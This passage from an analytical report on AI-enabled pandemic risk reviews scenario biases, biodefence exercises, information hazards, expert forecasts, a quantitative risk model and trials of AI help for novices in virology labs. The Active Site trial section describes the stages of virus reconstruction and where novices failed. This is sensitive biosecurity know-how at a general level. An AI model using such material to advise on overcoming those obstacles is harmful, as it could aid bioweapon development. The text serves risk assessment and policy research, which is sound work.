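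Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. This is a little unfair, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", while the students moved only about 16%. However, only 29 mechanics took part. A later experiment, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased by missing branches but still did not adjust fully.

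People may make this error because they reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree included the main causes. They would be right about a tree in a car manual. The assumption is riskier for a threat with no history, because the person drawing the tree may not know the main causes either. The 2006 US bioterrorism assessment, with its list of 28 agents, had the same weakness.

### How both errors fit together

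Suppose, for illustration, that a disaster can happen in two ways. One is a story with five steps, each with an independent 50% chance of succeeding, so the chance that the whole story happens is 0.5^5, or about 3%. The other is any of twenty unlisted routes, each with a 0.1% chance. The chance that at least one of them leads to disaster is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. The total chance of disaster is therefore about 5%.

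The five-step story is easy to tell and seems much likelier than it is. Heuer explains that people tend to average the probabilities of the steps, which gives 50% here, when they should multiply them, which gives 3%. Nobody tells stories about the twenty unlisted routes, so they seem to add nothing to the total probability.

| How an analyst reaches an estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Multiplies the steps and allows for the unlisted routes | 5% |
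| Multiplies the steps and forgets the unlisted routes | 3% |
| Averages the steps and forgets the unlisted routes | 50% |
| Finds the story far-fetched and thinks of no other route | About 0% |

The analyst who says 50% has made both errors, overrating the story sixteenfold and ignoring other routes that make up two-fifths of the true risk. Learning to multiply the probabilities of the story's steps would bring the estimate down to 3%, which is much better but too low because it still leaves out the other routes. Tversky and Kahneman warned of this combination when they wrote that scenarios make an outcome that needs a series of likely steps seem more likely than an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways.

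Multiplication can also mislead, because the steps of a plan are rarely independent. A group with the skill and money to complete one step is more likely to manage the next. If the first step has a 50% chance and each later step has an 80% chance once the previous one has succeeded, the story's probability is about 20%, not 3%. A sceptic can also make almost any danger look negligible by dividing it into more steps, since ten steps at 50% each give about 0.1%. Someone who wants to raise the alarm can assume 200 unlisted routes instead of twenty, which increases their combined chance from 2% to 18%. These calculations show how the errors arise, but the number of routes and the chance of each step still have to be estimated, and people disagree about both for AI-enabled pandemics.

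### The unfamiliar and the improbable

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, described underimagining in his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. He wrote of "a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A contingency that planners have not seriously considered seems strange to them, so they judge it improbable and see no need to consider it. As a result, nobody does the work that might overturn that judgement.

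The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for the US government, concluded in 2004 that the most important failure had been "one of imagination", but its own evidence shows that people had imagined such an attack and given it too little weight. Richard Clarke, the White House's counter-terrorism coordinator, told the commission that he owed his awareness of the danger more to Tom Clancy's novels than to intelligence warnings. In 1999 analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration considered whether al-Qaeda might hijack an aircraft for a suicide attack. They thought it unlikely, because dead hijackers could not bargain for the release of prisoners. They were reasoning from what earlier hijackers had wanted, which is a sensible use of base rates unless new hijackers have different aims.

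Schelling's remark removes a bad reason for dismissing strange threats, but it does not make them more credible, although it is sometimes used as if it did. Most of the strange things that planners could imagine will never happen. The 9/11 Commission knew which one had, but an inquiry in August 2001 would have faced a long list of possible attacks, with no obvious reason to put that one at the top.

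The commission suggested a way to use imagination without believing every scenario it produces. Officials should work out how a surprise attack might happen, identify the signs that would precede it, look for those signs, and prepare defences against the most dangerous possibilities. This makes a scenario partly testable, because analysts who look hard for the signs and do not find them should lower their estimate of its likelihood. The method works only if analysts agree in advance that a failed search will count against the scenario, which they did not do for Iraq's supposed mobile laboratories. Small biological projects may also leave few signs to find.

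### What an exercise can show

In a tabletop exercise, participants discuss how they would respond to an invented crisis that the organisers reveal in stages. One of the best known is Dark Winter, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies and several partners held near Washington in June 2001. Former senator Sam Nunn played the US president during a smallpox attack. Two weeks into the scenario, there were 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths. The organisers projected that the fourth wave of infections could bring three million cases and a million deaths.

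Those projections depended heavily on the organisers' assumption that each patient would infect ten others, so that an initial 3,000 cases became 30,000, then 300,000, then three million. In a study published later that year, Raymond Gani and Steve Leach estimated from historical outbreaks that a patient would infect between 3.5 and 6 people in a modern population. With five instead of ten, the fourth wave would have had 375,000 cases, an eighth as many. The organisers defended ten as reasonable for a country with little immunity and doctors who had never seen the disease. It may have been a fair choice for a severe case, but people who remember the projected million deaths usually forget that the figure depended on it.

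The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological Threats* (2010) makes this criticism of such exercises in general, saying that they "often have used unrealistic values for critical disease parameters". The centre's complaint that threat assessments ignore attackers' difficulties also applies to exercises, since a typical one begins after the attack has succeeded. Participants spend hours on the consequences and little or no time on the steps that might have failed, which makes those steps easy to forget.

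Organisers usually reply that an exercise is meant to find weaknesses, not to forecast. An airline can train pilots to deal with an engine fire without thinking one is likely. This is a good defence of holding exercises, but it implies that they can provide evidence only about things their designers did not write into them. The designers of Dark Winter chose the attack and the rate of spread, so the death toll is not evidence of how dangerous terrorists are. The exercise did provide evidence about the shortage of smallpox vaccine, because the country really had far too little for everyone.

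However, even a weakness that a scenario reveals can depend on its designers' assumptions. Health workers eradicated smallpox largely by finding patients and vaccinating the people around them, which takes much less vaccine than protecting a whole population. Whether the American stockpile was dangerously small therefore depended partly on how fast the disease would spread, which the designers had chosen.

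In 2021, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation in Washington, and the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders, held one of a series of joint biological exercises. In the scenario, terrorists released an unusual strain of monkeypox in May 2022, and the resulting pandemic killed 270 million people. In May 2022, health officials discovered that monkeypox really was spreading in several countries outside Africa. The real outbreak had a natural origin and killed about 140 people in its first year. Organisations run many exercises, and a few will match later events in some respect by chance. The coincidence is therefore not proof of a plot, as some people believed, or proof that the organisers could see the future, as others might believe.

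The fifth exercise, in February 2025, was about AI and biology. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes how 14 senior figures from government, industry and research discussed a pandemic that an extremist group had started with a virus engineered using AI. The scenario included a fictional country, a named group with apocalyptic beliefs and a filmed news report. By the end, there had been 856,763,136 cases and 60,206,021 deaths. A computer model can easily produce such exact figures, but nobody could estimate the toll of a future pandemic that precisely, and the precision makes the scenario seem better founded than it is.

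The first finding Severance and colleagues list is that the scenario is "plausible" and worth acting on soon. Participants called it realistic given current AI tools and those expected in the near future. Several described it as the kind of event that worries security professionals despite its assumed low probability. They did not all agree about the obstacles, and some pointed out that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, which AI might not provide.

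This finding is a judgement about the threat itself, so it cannot be defended by saying that exercises do not forecast. It has some value, because the participants included people with long experience of biotechnology and counter-terrorism, who could have said that the story made no sense. But they gave their opinion after working through a vivid version of the event, as Carroll's students and Tetlock's specialists had done when they raised their estimates. "Plausible" is also so ambiguous that someone who thought the chance was 1 in 20 and someone who thought it was 1 in 20,000 could both have agreed with the finding.

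With little extra effort, organisers could ask participants for a probability before and after the exercise to see how much the story had changed their minds. They could also ask another group to judge the outcome without the story, as Tversky and Kahneman did in Istanbul. The exercise's other findings depend less on its plot. For example, one participant said that current tools for screening designs produced by biological AI "aren't very good", and engineers can check that whether or not an extremist group ever tries to use such designs.

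### The president and the novel

Fiction has also influenced officials outside exercises. *The Cobra Event*, a 1997 novel by Richard Preston, is about a man who attacks New York with a genetically engineered virus. Writers on biodefence often say that it persuaded President Bill Clinton to take bioterrorism seriously. The story goes back to a *New York Times* article of 26 April 1998, in which Judith Miller and William Broad reported that the book had alarmed Clinton so much that he asked intelligence experts to assess its credibility. Miller and Broad repeated the story in *Germs*, their 2001 book with Stephen Engelberg, so the book is not independent confirmation.

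The original report supports a narrower claim than the popular version. Clinton read a frightening novel and asked specialists to check it. He had other reasons to worry in early 1998. United Nations inspectors were in a standoff with Iraq, Ken Alibek had begun to speak publicly about the Soviet weapons programme, and Aum Shinrikyo had attacked the Tokyo subway three years earlier. Nobody can say how much of the later spending on biodefence was due to the novel.

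An expert asked whether a novel is credible can confirm only that its separate parts are possible, as with Curveball's laboratories, and not how likely they are to occur together. Preston had talked to weapons specialists and mixed chapters of real history into the plot. An expert who checks such a book will find many accurate details, and each one makes the whole story more convincing. A novel is more useful for suggesting questions that officials can investigate separately from the plot, such as who would notice the first cases.

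### What secrecy protects

Adding technical detail to a scenario about an engineered pandemic makes it more convincing and easier to check, but may also make it more useful to an attacker. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011, distinguished several ways in which true information can be dangerous. Specific data may help someone carry out a plan, though a general idea may be enough for someone who can work out the rest. Merely drawing attention to a possibility can also do harm. American warnings, for example, seem to have aroused al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons.

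Analysts may therefore publish a conclusion without the reasoning, or describe a threat in general terms and show the details only to officials. One forecasting tournament held back a question for this reason. Such caution can be right even when misuse is unlikely, because the possible harm is very large and nobody can take back what they have published.

Outsiders cannot check a claim that a certain kind of attack has become easier unless they know which steps have become easier, how the analyst knows and which steps remain hard. If this information is secret, they cannot tell a careful assessment from a careless one.

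A dispute over bird flu shows how this can happen in science. In 2011, two research teams reported making versions of H5N1 that spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier, who led one team, called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". That December, a US government advisory board recommended that journals publish the papers without key details. For weeks, most people knew the work from dramatic summaries. Then Fouchier explained that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. In March 2012, after reading revised papers, the board supported full publication, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

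The fuller information made the virus look less deadly than many people had feared, but it did not settle whether publication was wise. Six board members still voted against it, and a virus that doesn't kill ferrets can still be a serious concern. The board had been able to read the papers from the beginning, which suggests that a few well-informed reviewers cannot fully replace open discussion.

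Secrecy hampers arguments for alarm as well as arguments for reassurance. Someone who knows of a gap in a safeguard cannot describe it in public, so some of the best objections to reassuring claims go unheard. Sceptics who want to argue that an attack would fail face the same restriction, because a detailed explanation of why a plan would not work can tell an attacker what to fix. Both sides may then make claims without explaining them fully, and readers have to decide whom to trust.

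Secrecy also affects which scenarios people can picture, because technical assessments tend to reach the public without their details. Novelists and exercise designers can invent a country, a villain and a death toll without revealing anything dangerous. As a result, the most vivid accounts of an engineered pandemic that most people encounter are fictional. If the experiments on imagination are a guide, people will give these accounts too much weight and the technical assessments too little.

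Analysts can reduce the problem without publishing anything dangerous. They can state the probability of an outcome without explaining how it could happen, say how confident they are, and name the kinds of evidence that would change their minds. They can let sceptics with security clearance read the full assessment and publish their judgement of its quality. They can also seal dated forecasts and open them later, which would at least stop people from forgetting their failed predictions.

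## Expert estimates of AI-enabled pandemic risk

Several groups have published estimates of the risk of an AI-enabled pandemic. Some ask experts for the overall probability. Others divide the event into parts, estimate the probability of each and multiply them. Either way, a forecaster who puts the risk of an epidemic at 0.3% a year considers odds of about 330 to 1 against one in a given year fair.

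### The 2025 forecasting study

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. The experts included biologists from leading university laboratories and biosecurity researchers from think tanks, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work.

Everyone estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. This threshold is lower than the word "pandemic" suggests. Covid-19 killed more than twice that many people in the UK alone, and the mild influenza pandemic of 2009 would have met the threshold if people had caused it. The 1977 influenza may even be a precedent. If a vaccine trial caused it and enough people died, one such event has happened in about 80 years, a rate of a little over 1% a year.

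The median expert estimate was 0.3%. The researchers then asked how the estimate would change under thirteen hypothetical AI capabilities, described in the memo *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. One was that by early 2026 AI would match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. Under that assumption, the median rose to 1.5%. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

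| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 | Same risk every year for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the test | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

The last column gives the ten-year risk, calculated as 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, where *p* is the yearly risk. It helps show how large the yearly estimates are, but none of the experts forecast it. They estimated the risk for a single year. The formula assumes that risk stays constant, but AI is likely to change over the following nine years.

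The bottom row assumes that all of the following safeguards are in place. AI companies would keep the weights of their most capable models private and protect those models against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. The major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The experts thought these safeguards together would remove about nine-tenths of the extra risk. But they were told to assume the safeguards, so their estimate leaves out the chance that governments never adopt them.

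### Reading a conditional forecast

The 0.3% estimate already allows for the possibility that AI will gain the capability in question, so the rise to 1.5% does not isolate that capability's effect. Someone who gives both answers cannot consistently think the capability more than 20% likely, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already comes to 0.3%, which leaves no risk at all if AI does not gain the capability. Most of the experts would have been under this limit, since they did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030.

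An expert asked to imagine AI matching top virologists by early 2026 has to imagine that AI has advanced much faster than they expected, probably in many other areas too. Some of the fivefold rise in estimated risk may be due to those other advances.

AI met the condition by April 2025, but a later survey suggests that the experts' estimate did not rise to 1.5%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that some months after AI had passed the test, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists a similar question about 2028. The median was still 0.3%, even though the event was defined slightly more broadly, to include an epidemic that caused $1 trillion in damage.

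The two surveys had different participants, which may explain part of this. Some AI companies had also strengthened their safeguards by then. People may also see a test as a milestone until a model passes it, and then notice what the test leaves out. The surveys cannot separate these explanations, but they show that 1.5% is a poor guide to what forecasters believed once the condition was true.

A median also doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. In the later survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The institute's charts of the 2025 study show a margin of error around each median, but that margin describes how far the median might move with a different sample of experts and gives little indication of how far apart the experts' estimates were.

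### The 2022 tournament

Experts and superforecasters had disagreed much more three years earlier. From June to October 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast various catastrophes, wrote down their reasons and tried to change one another's minds. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that 89 of them were superforecasters and only 14 were specialists in biological risk, eight of whom were graduate students.

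The organisers kept some questions out of the main tournament. They feared that a debate about how a pathogen could kill a tenth of humanity, or all of it, would itself be an information hazard. They asked for those probabilities in separate surveys before and after the tournament, without asking for reasons. These are the medians from the final survey:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biological risk experts |
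|---|---|---|
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity | 1% | 0.85% |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of humanity | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogen causes human extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Engineered pathogen causes human extinction | 0.01% | 1% |

The groups' estimates were closest for natural catastrophes, which have at least some historical record, and differed a hundredfold for extinction by an engineered pathogen. Not writing down the reasons for the estimates was a sensible precaution, but it means nobody can explain that gap. Only seven of the experts completed the final survey, so their median is a single expert's estimate.

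Participants did debate a smaller catastrophe, in which an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of the world's population (about 80 million people) within five years. The experts' median forecast was a 10.25% chance by 2100, and the superforecasters' was 4%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts the tournament's forecasts into yearly risks, which for the experts are 0.18% until 2030, 0.35% from then until 2050, and only 0.05% for the rest of the century. Perhaps the experts expected defences to catch up after 2050. With so few people, the drop could also be an accident of whose forecast was the median.

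The experts' answers are hard to reconcile. They gave an engineered pathogen an 8% chance of killing 80 million people by 2050. Yet their median estimate of how many times a biological weapon would be used and kill at least 100,000 people by that date was zero, both for states and for non-state actors. Laboratory accidents could explain some of the difference. Some questions were also optional, so the medians may come from different people. Williams also suggests that forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates of how a catastrophe would happen.

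Much of the forecasters' disagreement was over whether to include failed attempts and suspected laboratory escapes in the base rate for human-caused events. Most counted only successful cases, which gave them a base rate of zero for most of the questions on biological weapons, so they had to use their own judgment to decide how far above zero their estimates should be.

Risk estimates also depend heavily on who takes part, as comparing the tournament with the 2025 study shows. In 2022, the tournament's experts put the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic with 80 million deaths at 0.35% for the decades after 2030. The 2025 experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The probabilities are almost the same, but the first event is 800 times deadlier. AI improved enormously between the two studies, which should have raised the later estimate. The most likely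 explanation is that the tournament recruited some of its experts from among people who study existential risk.

In 2022, both groups thought biology was less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a global catastrophe. That ranking treats AI and biology as separate dangers, which has become harder to do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Some participants argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. If so, an engineered pandemic could be counted as either an AI catastrophe or a biological one.

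### Multiplying the parts

A single overall estimate doesn't show the expert's reasoning. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, sets out the reasoning as a calculation. His model covers epidemics that an individual or very small group deliberately starts with a virus. It leaves out states, larger groups and accidents.

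In the model, Righetti multiplies the number of people who would be capable of such an attack by the share of them who would try in a given year, and then by the chance that an attempt grows into an epidemic. If, for illustration, 100,000 people were capable, one in ten million of them tried each year and one attempt in five succeeded, the risk would be 0.2% a year. Multiplying this risk by the average number of deaths in such an epidemic gives the expected deaths per year.

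He then supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, that it also helps attackers plan, and that nobody adds new safeguards. He gives each factor a range of values. A computer picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this 100,000 times. The brackets show the middle 90% of the results.

| | Today's baseline | With the AI capabilities |
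|---|---|---|
| Capable people | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic each year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths each year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less inclined to try. The difference in the bottom row is 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, a loss he values at about $100 billion.

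Righetti's own model may imply that AI adds more than 12,000 deaths a year. "Expected deaths" normally means an average, but his figures of 2,000 and 14,000 are medians of the simulated results, and a few very bad simulations pull the average far above the median. If the results have the same skewed shape that he assumes for most of his inputs, the averages are about four times as high, and AI adds roughly 50,000 deaths a year. A government that compares this threat with others by average harm would want the larger figure.

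Because the factors are multiplied, raising two together can also add more expected deaths than the two separate increases combined. When Righetti raises only the success rate of people with science degrees, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. When he raises only their willingness to try, to one in a million, the total stays below 33,000. Raising both takes it above 100,000. A study that measured only success rates could therefore miss much of the danger if AI also makes more people willing to try.

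### Why the ranges are so wide

Uncertainty grows with each multiplication. Suppose an analyst multiplies four estimates, each of which could be up to three times too high or too low, so that the highest plausible value of each is nine times the lowest. If the errors are unrelated, some will cancel, and the highest plausible product is 81 times the lowest. If the errors all run in the same direction, it is 6,561 times the lowest. That may well happen, because an analyst who overrates attackers' skill will probably overrate their number and determination too.

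Righetti asked eleven outsiders to review the model. Their median answers spanned about one order of magnitude for the number of capable people, two for the risk of an epidemic, and three for the expected deaths.

The factors also differ in how uncertain they are. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change each part of a similar model. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about probabilities of success. Estimates of how much AI might multiply the number of attempts have no upper limit like the 100% cap on a probability.

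Righetti's estimate of a sevenfold rise, from 0.15% without the AI capabilities to 1.0% with them, is less uncertain than either percentage. Nobody knows how often an attempt would grow into an epidemic, for example, but Righetti uses the same value with and without AI, so it cancels out when he compares the two. The overlap between his ranges for the two cases therefore doesn't imply that AI could make no difference. The sevenfold figure still depends on his assumptions about what AI would do.

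The reviewers were six subject experts and five superforecasters. They included Kathleen Vogel, a critic of narrowly technical threat assessments. Their median estimates were close to Righetti's, with the risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6% a year and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. Individual estimates varied widely, and for some factors one reviewer's whole range lay above another's. The reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before answering. He acknowledges that this may have anchored them to his figures, so the similar medians are weaker support for his estimates.

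In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to use expected harm to set a common limit on what AI companies may release. They worked out illustrative figures for cyberattacks but judged that the evidence on biological misuse cannot yet support a quantitative limit. This is compatible with Righetti's work. A range from 0.15% to 13% a year is enough to show a government that a threat deserves attention, but it is too wide to use as a pass-or-fail rule for companies.

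### What security officials think

The forecasting studies drew mostly on scientists, policy researchers and professional forecasters. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) instead surveyed 111 American national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Most had worked in government, with a median of ten years' service. They answered between April and July 2026, and only 25 completed the section on chemical and biological weapons.

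Of the respondents to that section, 52% thought AI favoured attackers over defenders and 12% thought the reverse. About 70% said AI was already making the development of biological weapons meaningfully more likely or would do so within two to three years. Another 12% thought it would probably never do so. Most accepted that AI can already design pathogens, but they disagreed about whether this matters much while the practical work remains hard, and about whether small groups or states were the main threat.

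There were 25 participants, so 52% is 13 people and 12% is three. Even in a random sample of that size, the true share who think AI favours attackers could be anywhere from about 31% to 72%. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited participants through professional networks instead, and warn that people who see AI as an important policy issue are probably overrepresented.

Analysts also can't convert these answers into a probability of an epidemic. One person might think AI has doubled the yearly risk from 0.005% to 0.01%, while another thinks it has raised the risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. Both could call the increase meaningful, even though their estimates of the current yearly risk differ by a factor of 150.

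### What agreement is worth

The published estimates are of different things, although they look fairly close together, with most between about 0.05% and 2% a year. The last row below comes from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, a website that combines many people's forecasts. Its combined forecast in October 2025 was a 7% chance before 2030, or about 1.7% a year.

| Estimate | Event | Chance per year |
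|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity (2030–2050) | 0.06% |
| Biological risk experts, 2022 | The same | 0.35% |
| GovAI model, 2025 | Lone attacker or tiny group starts an epidemic | 0.15% |
| Experts, 2025 study | Human-caused epidemic kills over 100,000 people | 0.3% |
| Online forecasters, 2025 | Bioengineering causes a major epidemic in people, animals or plants | 1.7% |

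The estimates are also not independent. Righetti drew on the 2025 survey to set several of his factors, and the institute recommended his five superforecasters because of their answers to that survey. Bridget Williams worked on the tournament analysis, both of the institute's later surveys and the national security survey. The field is small, so this overlap is not improper. But if the 2025 survey was wrong about something, Righetti's model may contain the same mistake, and its similar result would then not confirm the survey's.

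Experts can also come to agree without becoming more accurate. Three months later, Parry and colleagues showed their forecasters the results of a laboratory trial of AI assistance, together with everyone's forecasts. Among the 65 who replied, the median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the answers moved much closer together. Because the forecasters saw the results and the forecasts at the same time, it is unclear how much of the change came from the evidence and how much from moving towards the group.

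The experts deserve more trust on the direction of AI's effect than on the size of the risk. The 2025 experts thought that certain AI capabilities would multiply the risk by five, Righetti's model gives a factor of seven, and his reviewers' medians give six. People who disagree enormously about the size of the risk can agree on AI's effect because it depends less on unknowns. These are still judgements about hypothetical capabilities, and the people who made them had read many of the same papers.

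A decade without an AI-enabled pandemic would hardly test experts' estimates of the yearly risk, but some of the judgments behind those estimates are easier to check. Virologists who say that beginners will struggle in a laboratory have watched beginners struggle, and researchers can repeat the observation with beginners who have AI help. No expert has comparable experience of how many capable people would want to start an epidemic, so even a unanimous estimate would be a guess. Righetti lists this number among the factors with the weakest evidence.

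## Tests of AI assistance and how expert expectations compared

In 2025, researchers could check two sets of expectations about AI and biology against results. AI models overtook human specialists on a written virology test more than five years before most forecasters had expected. But AI helped beginners with laboratory work much less than most forecasters had expected.

### A written test for virologists

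The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical work in virology laboratories, focusing on why experiments go wrong. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that runs it, left out overtly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and the person or model answering must pick all the correct ones. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that specialists had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

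Virologists got about 22% of the questions right, although the questions matched their own specialities. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%, better than 94% of the virologists.

The virologists' score of 22% understates how often they judged individual statements correctly, because one misjudged statement makes the whole answer wrong. Suppose every question had five statements and errors were independent. Someone who judged each statement correctly 74% of the time would score 22%, and someone who did so 85% of the time would score 44%. So although o3's score was double the virologists', its lead on any single statement may have been modest.

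Most of the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study had expected AI to reach this level only after 2030, but it did so within months of their answers.

The test measures only part of what an attacker would need. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the developers of Beam, a newer language model, describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. Whoever writes a test question has already noticed a problem, worked out which facts matter and described them in the right terms. A beginner in a laboratory has to do all of that before an AI model can help.

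### Beginners in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, studied such beginners from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Active Site randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

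The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Active Site gave them a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, but no instruction except safety training and a short course on using language models. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

The three core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, which together represent the work of reconstructing a virus. Participants used a virus not known to cause disease. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

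With so few successes, the true effect could be quite different. The 95% interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

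Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm in this kind of research. They want studies to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold improvement as an example. The Active Site trial was big enough to meet that standard, since it would almost certainly have detected an AI-driven rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 33%. But a doubling could matter too, and Active Site would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting one.

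AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 69% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 stages, and the AI group had a higher completion rate in 21 of them.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of the three core tasks and two simpler ones, and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval for this estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect or even slightly lowered the success rate. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

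### What forecasters had predicted

Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts (30) | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
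| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, mostly because they overestimated the beginners. They expected 30% of participants to succeed with only the internet, more than four times the actual figure. They thought AI would raise the success rate by about a third, whereas the superforecasters expected AI to double it. The virologists' experience may have misled them because the many beginners they have watched at work usually had a teacher nearby, and the people in the trial had none.

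These groups are small, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, superforecasters still came out lowest and virologists highest in more than three-quarters of the resamples. This is some evidence that a good forecasting record helps more than subject knowledge, but it comes from a single trial. The trial's designers did no better than the forecasters, since they had planned for a 40% success rate with AI.

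The trial's results had little effect on forecasters' view of the overall danger. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 people lowering their estimate, 30 leaving it unchanged and nine raising it. A small change makes sense because the estimate also covers laboratory accidents and attacks by skilled people, and a study of beginners provides little evidence about either.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how they would react if a later trial had a different result. If 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median estimate of the risk would be 0.7%. If half succeeded, it would be 1.3%. The experts in the earlier study had gone up to 1.5% when asked only to assume a high score on the written test. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, but it is odd that a high test score led to at least as high an estimate as half of all beginners completing the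 laboratory work, and the experts may have read too much into the test.

### From a good answer to a finished task

Both results can be true, because an AI model's ability to answer a question is not enough for a beginner to complete a task. The beginner has to ask the right question, the model has to answer it correctly, the beginner has to notice if it does not, and someone then has to do the physical work.

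Zhang and colleagues studied the stage before physical work. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, some with language models and some with only the internet. The novices were about four times as accurate with AI. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI did better than experts without it. The benefit was much larger than in the laboratory trial, which used models of about the same generation.

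The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. Novices therefore missed out on some of the models' ability even before any laboratory work, probably because they asked poor questions or did not trust correct answers. Only ten people did all the study's written and multiple-choice work, while the other 47 did coding and computer-based tasks.

Something similar may have happened in the Active Site trial. Four in ten people in the AI group never showed a model an image of their work, and those who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn some techniques better by watching than by reading. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped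 them.

The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. They looked closely at molecular cloning, which began with a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original data suggested that 56 people in the AI group had got this step right but only 12 of them went on to succeed, so a lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle.

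The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had asked for both the right and the wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a workable plan in their final attempt.

| What happened to the 77 people with AI | Number |
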